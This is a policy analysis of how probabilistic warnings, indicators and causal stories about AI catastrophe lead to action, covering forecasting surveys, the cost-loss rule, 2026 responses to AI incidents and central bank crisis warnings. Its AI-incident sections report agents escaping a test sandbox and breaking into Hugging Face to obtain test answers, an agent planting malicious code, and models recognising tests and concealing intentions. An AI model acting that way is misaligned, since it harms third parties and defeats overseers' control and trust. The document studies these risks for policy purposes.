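# Probabilistic warnings of AI catastrophe: indicators, causal narratives and action

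## What is a probabilistic warning, and when should it lead to action?

A probabilistic warning is a statement that a harm may occur, with an estimate of its likelihood. Weather services routinely issue such warnings, and AI researchers and professional forecasters now issue them about harms from AI, including human extinction. People with the power to respond often do nothing. One explanation is that they receive a probability without an account of how the harm would happen. However, a vivid account may distort their judgment by making an unlikely event feel likely.

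A warning about a danger can take the form of a probability, an indicator or a story. Consider an epidemic that people cause, by accident or on purpose, with help from a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind AI chatbots. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* gives the warning as a probability, based on the views of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on an epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting. Performance on that test can serve as an indicator. OpenAI's o3 model had matched such a team by April 2025, though most of the forecasters had not expected this until after 2030. In the story, hardly anyone who wants to make a biological weapon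 knows how, until an AI model can act as an expert adviser. Someone uses it to make a pathogen, and the release starts an epidemic. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) takes the core of this account from Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI policy.

An indicator is something observable whose change people take as evidence that a harm has become more or less likely, here the score on the virology test. A threshold is the value at which people think the indicator's meaning changes, here the human team's score. A trigger is a threshold with a response agreed in advance. The human team's score would have been a trigger if somebody had agreed beforehand what to do once a model reached it. A causal narrative, or story, is an account of how one event would lead to another and end in the harm. A scenario is a causal narrative worked out in detail under stated assumptions, often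 with figures.

A predictive distribution assigns probabilities to all the outcomes that people consider possible, from no epidemic to one that kills millions, whereas a single probability covers only one outcome. A tail risk is an unlikely outcome that would cause very large harm. Writers on financial crises distinguish between a shock, which is the event that sets off a crisis, and a vulnerability, which is a lasting weakness that would make a shock more damaging. In the epidemic example, DNA suppliers' failure to screen customers is a vulnerability, and an attacker's attempt to exploit it is the shock.

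### From warning to response

An early-warning system watches for signs of a coming harm and alerts those who can act. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction's *Early warning system* divides such systems into four parts: knowledge of the risk, monitoring and forecasting, communication of the warning, and preparedness to respond. If any one part fails, the whole system can fail.

De Perez, Berse and colleagues (2022) examined the deadliest and costliest weather disasters of this century and found the largest gaps in communication and the capacity to respond, not in forecasting. For example, PreventionWeb's *Why don't people always act on early warnings?* describes a study of the late 2023 floods in Somalia. Nearly all the participants, who were in Baidoa and Mogadishu, had received warnings and found them clear and timely, but most did not follow the advice. Some distrusted the source or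 thought that forecasting interfered with God's will. Others lacked the money to do what the warning recommended, or feared for their safety if they left. A better forecast would not have helped any of them. This finding applies only partly to AI, because the forecasts of AI catastrophe are themselves disputed.

The warning-response gap is the failure to act on a warning that was issued in time. Scholars of war have long studied it, including George and Holl (1997) in *The Warning-Response Problem and Missed Opportunities in Preventive Diplomacy*. Researchers still disagree about its cause. The usual explanation is a lack of political will. Meyer and Otto (2016), in *How to warn*, object that this excuses the people giving the warnings too readily, because much of what is later called a warning was only a sign or an indication that nobody had turned into one. They see a warning as an attempt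 to persuade, which can be done badly. Monnier, Benett and colleagues, in *Warning Without Response*, put more weight on institutions: unclear triggers, mandates that nobody takes full responsibility for, officials who want more certainty than the data can give, and a lack of means to respond quickly in some places.

All of these accounts assume that somebody ought to have acted. That is a separate question, and it needs a rule.

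### The cost-loss rule

Meteorologists have a simple rule for when to act on a probabilistic warning. Roulston and Smith (2004) explain it with Aesop's fable in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If six villagers respond to the boy's cry, each loses an hour's work worth $10, so responding costs $60. A wolf would kill three sheep worth $200 each, a loss of $600. If responding saves all the sheep, the villagers should respond whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds the cost divided by the loss, which is 60/600, or 10%.

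Most measures prevent only part of a loss. Write p for the probability of the harm, L for the loss, C for the cost of the measure and e for the share of the expected loss that it prevents. Without the measure, the expected loss is pL. With it, the expected total is C + (1 − e)pL. The measure is worth taking when it lowers the total, which happens when

p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C / (e × L).

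Suppose that a measure costs 2 and halves the chance of a loss of 100. It is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. An adviser who puts the probability at 1% expects the measure to save 0.5, so should reject it. An adviser who puts it at 10% expects the measure to save 5, so should accept it. They reach opposite decisions even though they agree on the measure's cost, its effect and the size of the loss.

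Estimates of AI risk span this range. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey the Forecasting Research Institute ran in May and June 2026, experts estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median estimate was 1% by 2050 if AI progresses slowly. If it progresses rapidly, the median was 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100.

The probability needed to justify action falls below 1% if the loss is large enough or the measure cheap enough. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death and derives a willingness to pay of $100,000 per person to escape a 1% risk, which is more than a year's output per head. Spread over two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP every year, depending heavily on how well the spending works. If L is large enough,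 almost any probability is high enough to justify action, and the decision depends mainly on e, the share of the danger that a measure would remove.

The rule also guarantees many false alarms, meaning warnings not followed by the harm. If someone acts on sound estimates of 4%, the harm will fail to occur about 96 times in 100. The villagers in Aesop's fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms. Roulston and Smith model how a forecaster should warn people who comply less as false alarms multiply. In the simplest version of the model, every forecast probability is equally common, and the share of people who comply equals the probability at which the forecaster starts to warn. When protection costs very little relative to the loss, the ordinary rule would have the forecaster warn at almost any probability, but the best threshold in this version is 1/√3, or about 58%. At the time,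 the UK Met Office was using a threshold of 60% for its early warnings of severe weather.

Raising the threshold for a warning helps little with rare catastrophes, because high-probability forecasts of them almost never occur and a forecaster who waits for one will rarely warn at all. Roulston and Smith find that in such cases a higher threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5%.

A decision-maker may also sensibly aim to limit the worst losses rather than the average loss. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) analyses a hazard that occurs on one day in thirty, where protection costs a tenth of the loss it would prevent. The forecaster should accept false warnings on 8% of harmless days to minimise the average loss, but on 23% to limit the worst monthly losses. The difference grows as the hazard becomes rarer. A government that cares more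 about avoiding ruin than about avoiding waste therefore has reason to act on weaker warnings than the cost-loss rule would support.

### What the rule leaves out

The formula assumes that the same person bears the cost and the loss. But a company that holds back an AI model bears the cost of doing so, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most mental work, in which the loser gets almost nothing. In that race, even a limited disaster that raised every developer's estimate of the damage would barely change the decision to deploy first, unless it were severe enough for regulators to change the payoffs, for instance by making developers liable for harm. This result depends heavily on the loser getting almost nothing. If second place is worth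 having, a higher estimate of the danger should affect the decision more.

The formula also leaves out blame. An official who orders an expensive precaution against a 4% risk will probably look foolish, while doing nothing will probably bring no blame. *Warning About Conflicts and Pandemics* (Meyer, 2020) notes that many people in 2020 still remembered the accusation that Britain had overreacted to the mild swine flu of 2009. That memory gave officials a reason to hesitate over the next warning, but no estimate of C would have included it.

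Another option is to wait for more research before deciding. In the earlier example, a measure costs 2 and halves the chance of a loss of 100. Suppose the 10% risk estimate averages two equally likely views, one in which the risk is 1% and one in which it is 19%. Acting now has an expected net gain of 3. If research could settle which view is right before any harm occurred, it would be better to wait and act only if the risk is 19%, for an expected gain of 3.75. But harm could occur during the research. If a tenth of the risk falls within the waiting period, the expected gain from waiting drops to about 3.3, which is still better than acting now. If a fifth does, it drops to 2.8, and acting now is better.

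Sometimes evidence arrives that bears on a warning. Parry, Williams and colleagues' *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* describes a randomised trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks on laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with LLMs and the internet, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with the internet alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27% and 12%. After the forecasters saw the results, their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The virology test score, taken alone, had therefore overstated how much the models of mid-2025 would help novices in practice. But a fall from 0.3% to 0.2% changes a decision only if the threshold for action lies between the two, and the trial is limited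 evidence about later models.

Finally, p does not show which measure to take. In the survey on AI and epidemics, the experts put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. With protections against misuse of the models and compulsory screening of DNA orders, their estimate fell to 0.4%. Those safeguards would remove about 68% of the risk, so with the same cost of 2 and loss of 100, the threshold for action would be just under 3%. This 68% is the quantity e, a causal claim that nobody could have estimated without some idea of how an attacker would proceed and where the safeguards would hinder the attack. Without such knowledge, Monnier and colleagues write, a system can detect the onset of violence while nobody can tell what to do because the causes are unclear.

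### Why AI catastrophe is a hard case

Storm forecasters can learn from thousands of past storms, but there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. Carpenter and colleagues argue that a more fundamental problem is that nobody can list the possible outcomes of advanced AI, which a probability distribution requires. Drug regulators may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is, whereas no one has yet imagined many of the harms that AI might do.

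Experts disagree too widely for their opinions to fill the gap. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that when 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. Both averages exceed a 4% threshold for action, but only the mean exceeds a 10% threshold. Answers also depend on wording. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a survey in which asking about the automation of labour, rather than about machines able to do most human professions, moved the median forecast date by more than 69 years.

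Checking calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, could show which weather forecaster is right. One would take a few hundred days on which a forecaster said 4% and count how many turned out badly. No such count is possible for a catastrophe that can happen only once. The nearest substitute is the forecasters' record on smaller questions, which is discouraging. They expected AI to reach the virologists' score years later than it did, and to help novices in the laboratory far more than it did. Because these errors run in opposite directions, there is no obvious correction to apply to their estimates of catastrophe. Agreement would not prove calibration either. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models, whose answers clustered around 10%, and thinks they were probably echoing their training data, including published polls.

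Successful prevention would be just as hard to recognise. When a predicted catastrophe doesn't happen, the warning may have been mistaken, people may have been lucky, or prevention may have worked. Slate cites Y2K, the fear that computers would fail at the start of the year 2000. Little went wrong, which is consistent both with a threat that was never serious and with a repair programme that worked. If governments restrict AI development and no catastrophe follows, people who thought the danger imaginary will feel confirmed, and the next warning will meet more resistance.

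### Stories, triggers and the case against stories

One argument that warnings need causal narratives is that officials have to choose between measures, and to compare them they need to know how the harm would unfold and where each measure would interrupt it. Carpenter and colleagues add that in a field without precedents the narrative has to come before the probability, since nobody can estimate the chance of an event that nobody has described. Meyer makes a related point about persuasion, suggesting that the pandemic model from Imperial College London impressed British ministers partly because it showed how deaths would develop under each policy on offer.

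Advocates of agreed triggers accept much of this, but they deny that the person who acts needs to know the causal story. Experts can do the causal reasoning in advance, choose an indicator, and settle the response. When the indicator crosses the agreed threshold, the response follows, and no one has to argue for it in the middle of a crisis. Monnier and colleagues call for clear thresholds of this kind in conflict prevention, and Karnofsky's "if-then" commitments apply the idea to AI. Under such a commitment, if a model shows a certain dangerous capability, its developer takes a stated step, such as shutting it down. The weak point is the choice of indicator. The virology test looked like a sensible one, but the later trial with novices suggests that a trigger tied to it would have fired early. Defenders of the trigger could answer that it is better to act too early than too late.

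One argument against using stories as warnings is that each added detail makes an account more vivid but less likely to come true as told. A chain of five steps, each 80% likely given the one before, has about a 33% chance of happening in full, yet a listener who finds every step plausible may well believe the whole chain. A familiar story can also draw attention away from the danger that actually arrives. Meyer suggests that European officials underestimated the coronavirus partly because they had planned for influenza. On this view, an honest warning gives a probability and its uncertainty, and anyone who uses a story to get more action from the same evidence is misleading people. Carpenter and colleagues want far more stories about AI, but they take this worry seriously enough to keep the people who write the scenarios separate from the insurance underwriters who estimate how likely they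 are.

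## What has moved governments and companies to act on AI so far?

Experts have published probabilities of AI catastrophe for years, but in 2026 governments and companies responded more visibly to two events. In April, the AI company Anthropic revealed Mythos, a model that can find and exploit flaws in widely used software. In July, agents from its rival OpenAI (AI systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Most of the responses were statements, voluntary schemes or bills that have not become law.

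### Expert probabilities

Some of the highest estimates come from inside the field. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, who in 2023 put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. It also quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who sees a 10–25% chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong" for civilisation. Under the cost-loss rule, either figure would justify very expensive precautions. Anthropic has still kept building more capable models, as expected from the race between developers described earlier.

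Estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction or similar disempowerment vary with who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean estimate of 50.5% among the audience before an event at Harvard. That is about three times the mean among the AI researchers surveyed in 2023, probably because worried people are more likely to attend such an event.

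The Forecasting Research Institute tries to avoid this problem with a standing panel, LEAP, of more than 300 experts, about 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts) and 1,400 members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported early results, in which the vast majority of forecasts fell far short of AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence. In the panel's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if AI progresses slowly and 1% if it progresses rapidly. In the same survey, the median estimate for an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come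 from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Valiaveedu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher figures from 272 experts. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how others reasoned. According to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, the experts judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. Even with cost-effective safeguards, they put five risks above 10%, including weapons and cyberattacks.

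Much of the gap comes from different definitions of catastrophe. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. Even so, the two sets of answers are hard to reconcile. If the 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10% likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030 would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. The risks surely overlap, which lowers this figure. But LEAP's median expert gave only a 62% chance, by 2050, of an event that required just 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. An official who wanted to act on one of these estimates would first have to decide which panel to believe.

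According to press reports, officials based the government measures of 2026 on AI capabilities and incidents, not on a percentage chance of catastrophe. They may have read such estimates without citing them. IDM notes that many risk management frameworks treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as "intolerable", a level that would normally make safeguards compulsory. Under such a rule, an expert estimate would trigger safeguards, but only if a government had adopted the rule for AI and agreed in advance whose estimate would count.

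### A causal account without a probability

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) aims to give policymakers a shared scientific assessment of AI risks. More than 100 experts contributed, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries. The report includes probabilities for AI progress, including some from a pilot study in which AI forecasting experts gave a median 20% chance that as much progress as occurred in the six years from 2018 to 2024 could soon take only two, while superforecasters gave 8%.

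The report gives no probability for loss of control, however, which it defines as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. Some experts think this could end in human extinction and others find it implausible, because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will behave and where people will deploy them. Bengio and colleagues add that researchers lack detailed models of the threat and estimates of the uncertainty, and cannot determine from current systems how the risk will grow.

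According to the report, people could lose control of an AI system only if it had the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. This outline of a causal narrative suggests where to intervene, for instance by limiting what AI systems may do in power grids or financial networks. But a government cannot use it to work out how much such limits are worth. The report also presents four scenarios for AI progress to 2030, from stagnation to systems that match people at most mental work. It calls all four plausible and does not say which is most likely.

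Readers can draw opposite conclusions from the missing number. Bengio and colleagues think that managing the risk could require substantial preparation despite the uncertainty. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), published in October, finds loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible and stresses that regulators must divide limited resources among several risks. It calls for clearer concepts and better measurement to reduce the danger of both overreaction and inaction.

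### The response to Mythos

Anthropic revealed its Mythos model in early April 2026. The company said the model had found thousands of unknown flaws in critical software, and gave access only to selected organisations. Nawar reports in *Central banks face AI-driven systemic risk* (Arab News) that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called an emergency meeting with the heads of major banks.

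The model also changed US policy. The Trump administration had abolished security reviews of AI models, but TechTarget reports that it reconsidered after Anthropic judged Mythos too dangerous to release, and that a government centre agreed to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before their release. An executive order followed in early June. Jen Easterly (2026), who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, describes it in *Trump Is Finally Facing Reality on A.I*. The order invites companies to give the government access to new models 30 days before release and sets up a clearinghouse to coordinate the repair of software flaws. An earlier version had a longer review, but President Trump dropped it hours before the planned signing over concern that it would hamper companies. The shorter review is voluntary, and Easterly points out that a company will be most tempted to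 skip it when competition is fiercest.

The US government took a more forceful step on 12 June, when it used an export-control directive to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Days earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had finished asking its panel when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert put the chance at 25% by 2028 and 50% by 2030. The directive did not count as such a restriction because the models had already been released, but it was a closely related step.

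Warnings from other institutions followed. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank (ECB), said on 17 June that AI could cause a financial crisis. The ECB had by then tested how 109 banks would cope with a severe AI-powered cyberattack, and most of the weaknesses it found had already received attention, according to The Next Web's *ECB's Lagarde says AI could trigger financial crises* (2026). Lagarde planned to write to the banks' chief executives to demand more investment in resilience. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries, also called for stronger safeguards.

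On 22 June the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI models would transform cyberattack and defence. "The timeline is not years, it is months," they said in a statement quoted in NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. By early August the White House had completed a framework for the voluntary reviews. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, reports that officials briefed the companies privately and do not plan to publish the details.

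Warnings about Mythos came with a short, familiar story in which a hostile government or criminal group gets such a model, finds an unrepaired software flaw, and uses it to disrupt a bank or a hospital. Hackers have done this for decades without AI, so few of the people warned would have doubted that it could happen. Each institution could also do something about it. Banks could repair their software, supervisors could test the banks, and the government could ask to see the next model early. None of these steps required an estimate of how likely a major attack was, partly because the early ones were cheap and would also help against ordinary hackers.

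Some observers suspected that claims about the danger went beyond the evidence. Nawar notes that a fall in software companies' share prices raised the question of whether the bank meeting reflected a real threat or was a signal meant to influence regulation. Fortune (2026) reports that McGraw, a security specialist, said the narrative from companies like Anthropic and OpenAI can outpace reality, and that "security loves a good story". Anthropic's claims about the danger of Mythos also advertised the model's power, but the company gave up sales by limiting access, which makes its warning more credible than one that cost it nothing.

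### The response to the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI disclosed the break-in on 21 July. Its agents had been taking a cybersecurity test in a supposedly isolated environment. According to California's later complaint, about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Hugging Face concluded the agents were trying to get the test answers, and that they reached five customer datasets. In February, Bengio and colleagues had written that AI agents could not yet operate independently for long enough to cause a loss of control. People contained the break-in, so it fell far short of that, but it showed that a large group of agents could sustain an attack for days.

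Two days after the disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), developers of the most powerful models would have to report serious incidents within 15 days and keep the ability to shut their models down. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or shutdown, and defying an emergency order would carry penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill would apply to systems that cost over $100 million to train and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

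The bill would probably not have covered the break-in that prompted it. It excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and applies only to systems offered to outside customers, whereas the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. A shutdown power would also have been of little use until somebody noticed the attack, and OpenAI took several days to realise that its agents were responsible. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, has argued for compulsory monitoring instead. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, quotes him as saying that AI systems cannot yet seize computers and resist being shut down. In terms of the cost-loss rule, the break-in raised lawmakers' estimates of p, and they then chose a measure with a low e for that kind of event. The story of a machine that refuses to be switched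 off may have influenced that choice more than the details of the incident did. A defender of the bill could reply that it is meant to prevent worse incidents than this one.

In August the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, discussed the break-in at a security conference and said that the administration wanted to avoid burdensome regulation (The CyberWire, 2026). In September the Senate blocked a bill by the Republican John Kennedy that would have required a human-controlled shutdown mechanism. The Kill Switch Act, a separate bill, was still in committee in late November, but Lieu hoped to pass it before the new Congress met in January 2027. House Democrats had just elected him to their fourth-highest post, which may improve the chances of some such law in 2027.

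States went further. Fifteen of them demanded an explanation from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California opened an investigation in September, issued a subpoena at the end of that month and sued OpenAI on 16 November. It alleges that OpenAI misled the public about safety, and it wants a court to order changes and make the company give up any profits from the practices at issue. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* that the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". If California is right, the company had ample indicators before July and did too little about them.

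OpenAI responded to California's lawsuit by saying the state had singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In late August the company had said it was isolating its tests more strictly, tightening limits on internet access and adding monitoring. These changes fit the incident more closely than the Kill Switch Act does, probably because OpenAI knew in detail how its agents had escaped.

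### Easterly's proposal for a weekly council

In *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (Oman Observer, August 2026), Easterly draws a broader lesson from the break-in and from a separate case in which an Anthropic agent tried to plant malicious code in open-source software. Easterly argues that institutions often have the signs of a coming disaster, as US agencies did before the attacks of September 11, but fail to put them together in a way that moves anyone to act.

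Under the proposal, the US government would convene an AI risks council every week. Technical leaders from the main AI companies would meet senior intelligence and security officials to examine incidents, near misses and new capabilities, including those of foreign models. They would ask which "most dangerous plausible story" fits the evidence, and how the government should respond if that story were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment covering the most plausible scenarios, the evidence for and against them, what remains unknown and steps to reduce the risk. A single White House official would receive it and could order more testing, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly says that none of this needs a new agency or law, and cites a CISA programme in which competing companies shared threat information as a precedent.

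The proposal addresses two causes of inaction described earlier: signs that nobody has turned into a warning, and responsibility that nobody fully holds. Its weakness is that the council would search for dangerous stories every week and would nearly always find one. Suppose each week's story has a 2% chance of being true. About one of the year's 52 stories would be true, and an official who treated them all as emergencies would soon stop listening. Easterly accepts that not every warning deserves drastic action. A 2% chance could easily justify an extra test of a model, which is cheap, but not a halt to its use across the economy. To decide which response a story justifies, the official would need to know its probability. Easterly asks for evidence on both sides but not for a probability.

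The companies would also be judging their own products. They have the best information about near misses, but they also have an interest in finding that the greatest danger comes from a competitor or from China.

### Will a clear warning come in time?

Many people who work on AI policy expect governments to take serious action only after a "warning shot", an incident that does limited harm but reveals a much larger danger while there is still time to prevent it. Some advocates of halting the development of more powerful AI think such an incident may never come. To work as a warning, it would have to happen early enough, shock people, be clearly caused by AI, and make people want to restrain AI rather than build more of it. Few of the obvious candidates meet all these conditions.

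An epidemic started with help from an AI model would certainly shock people, but investigators might never prove that AI had played a part, just as they have not settled the origin of COVID-19. Governments would also want AI's help in developing a vaccine. A cyberattack on a power grid would be easier to trace, but people may have grown used to such attacks by then, and the natural response would be to buy AI tools for defence. The response to Mythos supports the point about defence. The ECB told banks to strengthen their defences, and Lagarde said that "we cannot stop artificial intelligence".

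One reply is that small warnings can accumulate. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 led the US nuclear industry to set up a body to inspect its own plants, though it produced no treaty. After the far worse Chernobyl disaster in 1986, operators around the world copied the model. Governments also agreed two binding conventions on nuclear accidents within five months, because the International Atomic Energy Agency already existed and had the experts to draft them. On this view, the Hugging Face break-in may not need to produce a law by itself, since bills, investigators and testing arrangements now exist for the next incident. Some LEAP forecasters reasoned this way and expected warning events to bring compulsory safeguards before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

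The LEAP estimates seem to support them, since the median expert considers an event causing 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage far more likely by 2050 than a catastrophe. But the survey did not cover the more relevant question of whether a smaller disaster would come before a catastrophe if one happened. A dangerous system that could hide its intentions until it was hard to stop would give little warning. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, which makes such concealment easier to imagine. The nuclear comparison also depends on years passing between a small accident and a large one. Chernobyl came seven years after Three Mile Island, but the Hugging Face break-in came only three months after the announcement of Mythos.

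Both sides could therefore agree to prepare responses before the next incident, even though they disagree about whether governments can safely wait for one before restricting AI development.

### What the record can prove

It is tempting to conclude that stories move governments and probabilities do not. The record of 2026 fits that conclusion, but it fits others too. The responses also differ greatly in force:

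| Date in 2026 | Response | What it followed | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| April | Emergency meeting with heads of US banks | Mythos | None |
| Early June | Executive order on early access to new models | Mythos | Voluntary |
| 12 June | Directive suspending foreign access to two models | Release of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Binding |
| 22 June | Five Eyes statement | Advances in AI hacking | None |
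| 23 July | AI Kill Switch Act | Hugging Face break-in | Bill in committee |
| 16 November | California's lawsuit | Hugging Face break-in | Undecided |

The government issued the binding directive in response to a capability, without waiting for anyone to be harmed. It used export controls, a power it already had, and California likewise sued under existing laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Lieu and Moran, who wanted a new power, have only a bill. The strength of a response may therefore depend more on whether a legal tool is available than on the form of the warning.

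The warnings also concerned different dangers. Most of the published probabilities are about mass death or extinction, perhaps decades away, while Mythos and the break-in raised the prospect of cyberattacks within months. Officials might have ignored even a detailed story about extinction, and acted on a bare probability of cyberattacks next month. The two events also came with physical evidence, an identifiable company and an obvious next step, any of which could have persuaded officials without the story.

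There are too few cases to separate these influences by comparing one case with another. A fair test would keep the danger, the evidence and the available remedies the same, and change only whether people heard a number, a story or both.

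## How do central banks warn about financial instability?

The record of AI warnings is short, but central banks have published warnings about financial crises since the 1990s. A central bank issues a country's money and sets its interest rates. Most also try to prevent financial crises, in which so many banks or markets fail at once that households and firms can no longer borrow, save or make payments as usual. In their warnings, central banks describe how such a crisis could happen but rarely give a probability.

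Early systems for warning of financial crises typically relied on a single model that estimated the probability of a crisis from indicators such as a country's reserves relative to its short-term debt, according to Finance & Development (2009), a magazine of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Newer systems keep these models but add other evidence and judgement. The magazine also identifies a vulnerability and a shock for past crises. In Mexico's 1994 crisis, the vulnerability was the government's reliance on short-term foreign debt, and the shock was a tightening of US monetary policy, which made that debt harder to renew.

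### The method, step by step

Fell, Gardó and colleagues explain in *Communication for financial crisis prevention* (2024) that the ECB combines vulnerabilities and plausible shocks into "risk scenarios", also called narratives, which describe how a crisis would unfold. Other central banks do much the same. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, went through every step in a speech in April.

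Breeden began with three vulnerabilities. Private markets, where investors finance companies outside public exchanges, have grown about sixfold since 2008–09, to roughly $18 trillion, and have not faced a broad economic shock at that size. Hedge funds have borrowed heavily to trade British government bonds. Many assets look overpriced, especially shares in companies linked to AI.

Breeden next named a shock, war in the Middle East, that could slow growth and raise inflation and interest rates, hitting all borrowers at once. She then traced how losses would spread, starting with defaults in private credit, which could make investors doubt the stated value of other loans. If investors could not tell good loans from bad, they would charge every borrower as though it were likely to default, and sound British firms would find it harder to get credit.

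Breeden weighed these dangers against the system's resilience. Banks hold far more capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) than before the 2008 crisis, and household debt is close to its lowest level since the early 2000s. The last step is to warn or act. Breeden publicised the dangers, and the Bank prepared an exercise with banks and investors to learn how private markets would behave under stress.

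This is a causal narrative without a date or a probability. "I am not predicting the next crisis," Breeden said.

The IMF applied the same method to the AI industry in October. *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026) considers what would happen if AI investment and profits faltered. They examine 14 deals since 2023 in which AI companies received about $300 billion in equity and $650 billion in debt, in exchange for promises of $1.4 trillion in future revenue. For example, a chip maker might invest in a developer that promises to buy its chips. If the developer ran short of money, the chip maker would lose expected sales and the value of its investment, and the debt in such deals would be worth less. Vamvakidis and Wu therefore advise governments to limit this kind of borrowing, regardless of what might cause AI profits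 to fall.

### Why central banks do not predict a date

Most central banks publish their warnings in a financial stability report, usually twice a year. Britain, Norway and Sweden started the practice after banking crises in the early 1990s. The ECB's version, which dates from December 2004, opens with an overview of the main risks. It then covers governments, firms and households, then financial markets, banks, and other institutions such as investment funds and insurers. It also discusses policy. Reports often exceeded 200 pages in the early 2000s but are now 70 to 130 pages long.

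In May 2026, the ECB explained why it does not forecast crises. Fell, Gardó and colleagues (2026), in *From dictionaries to AI*, argue that a crisis often begins when a shock meets a vulnerability, and that the timing of shocks is hard or impossible to predict. Nobody could have said when a pandemic would arrive or what form it would take, but the ECB had already pointed out some of the vulnerabilities that COVID-19 exposed. Fell and colleagues add that a sound report can look wrong afterwards because the shock never came, the vulnerability shrank gradually or somebody acted in time.

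Starting from vulnerabilities also has a practical advantage, because a central bank can have good reason to fix a weakness even when every story about how it might fail is unlikely. Suppose that five different shocks each have a 1% chance of striking the same weakness and causing a loss of 100. A measure that costs 2 and halves the damage would save only 0.5 on average against any one shock, so no single warning would justify it. Against all five it would save 2.5, which is more than it costs.

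But such warnings are very hard to prove wrong, because a central bank that lists enough weaknesses will have mentioned almost anything that later breaks. Breeden notes that almost all the vulnerabilities in the Bank of England's reports before the 2008 crisis led to losses at the same time. The Bank had been good at spotting weaknesses, but naming them did not prevent the crisis.

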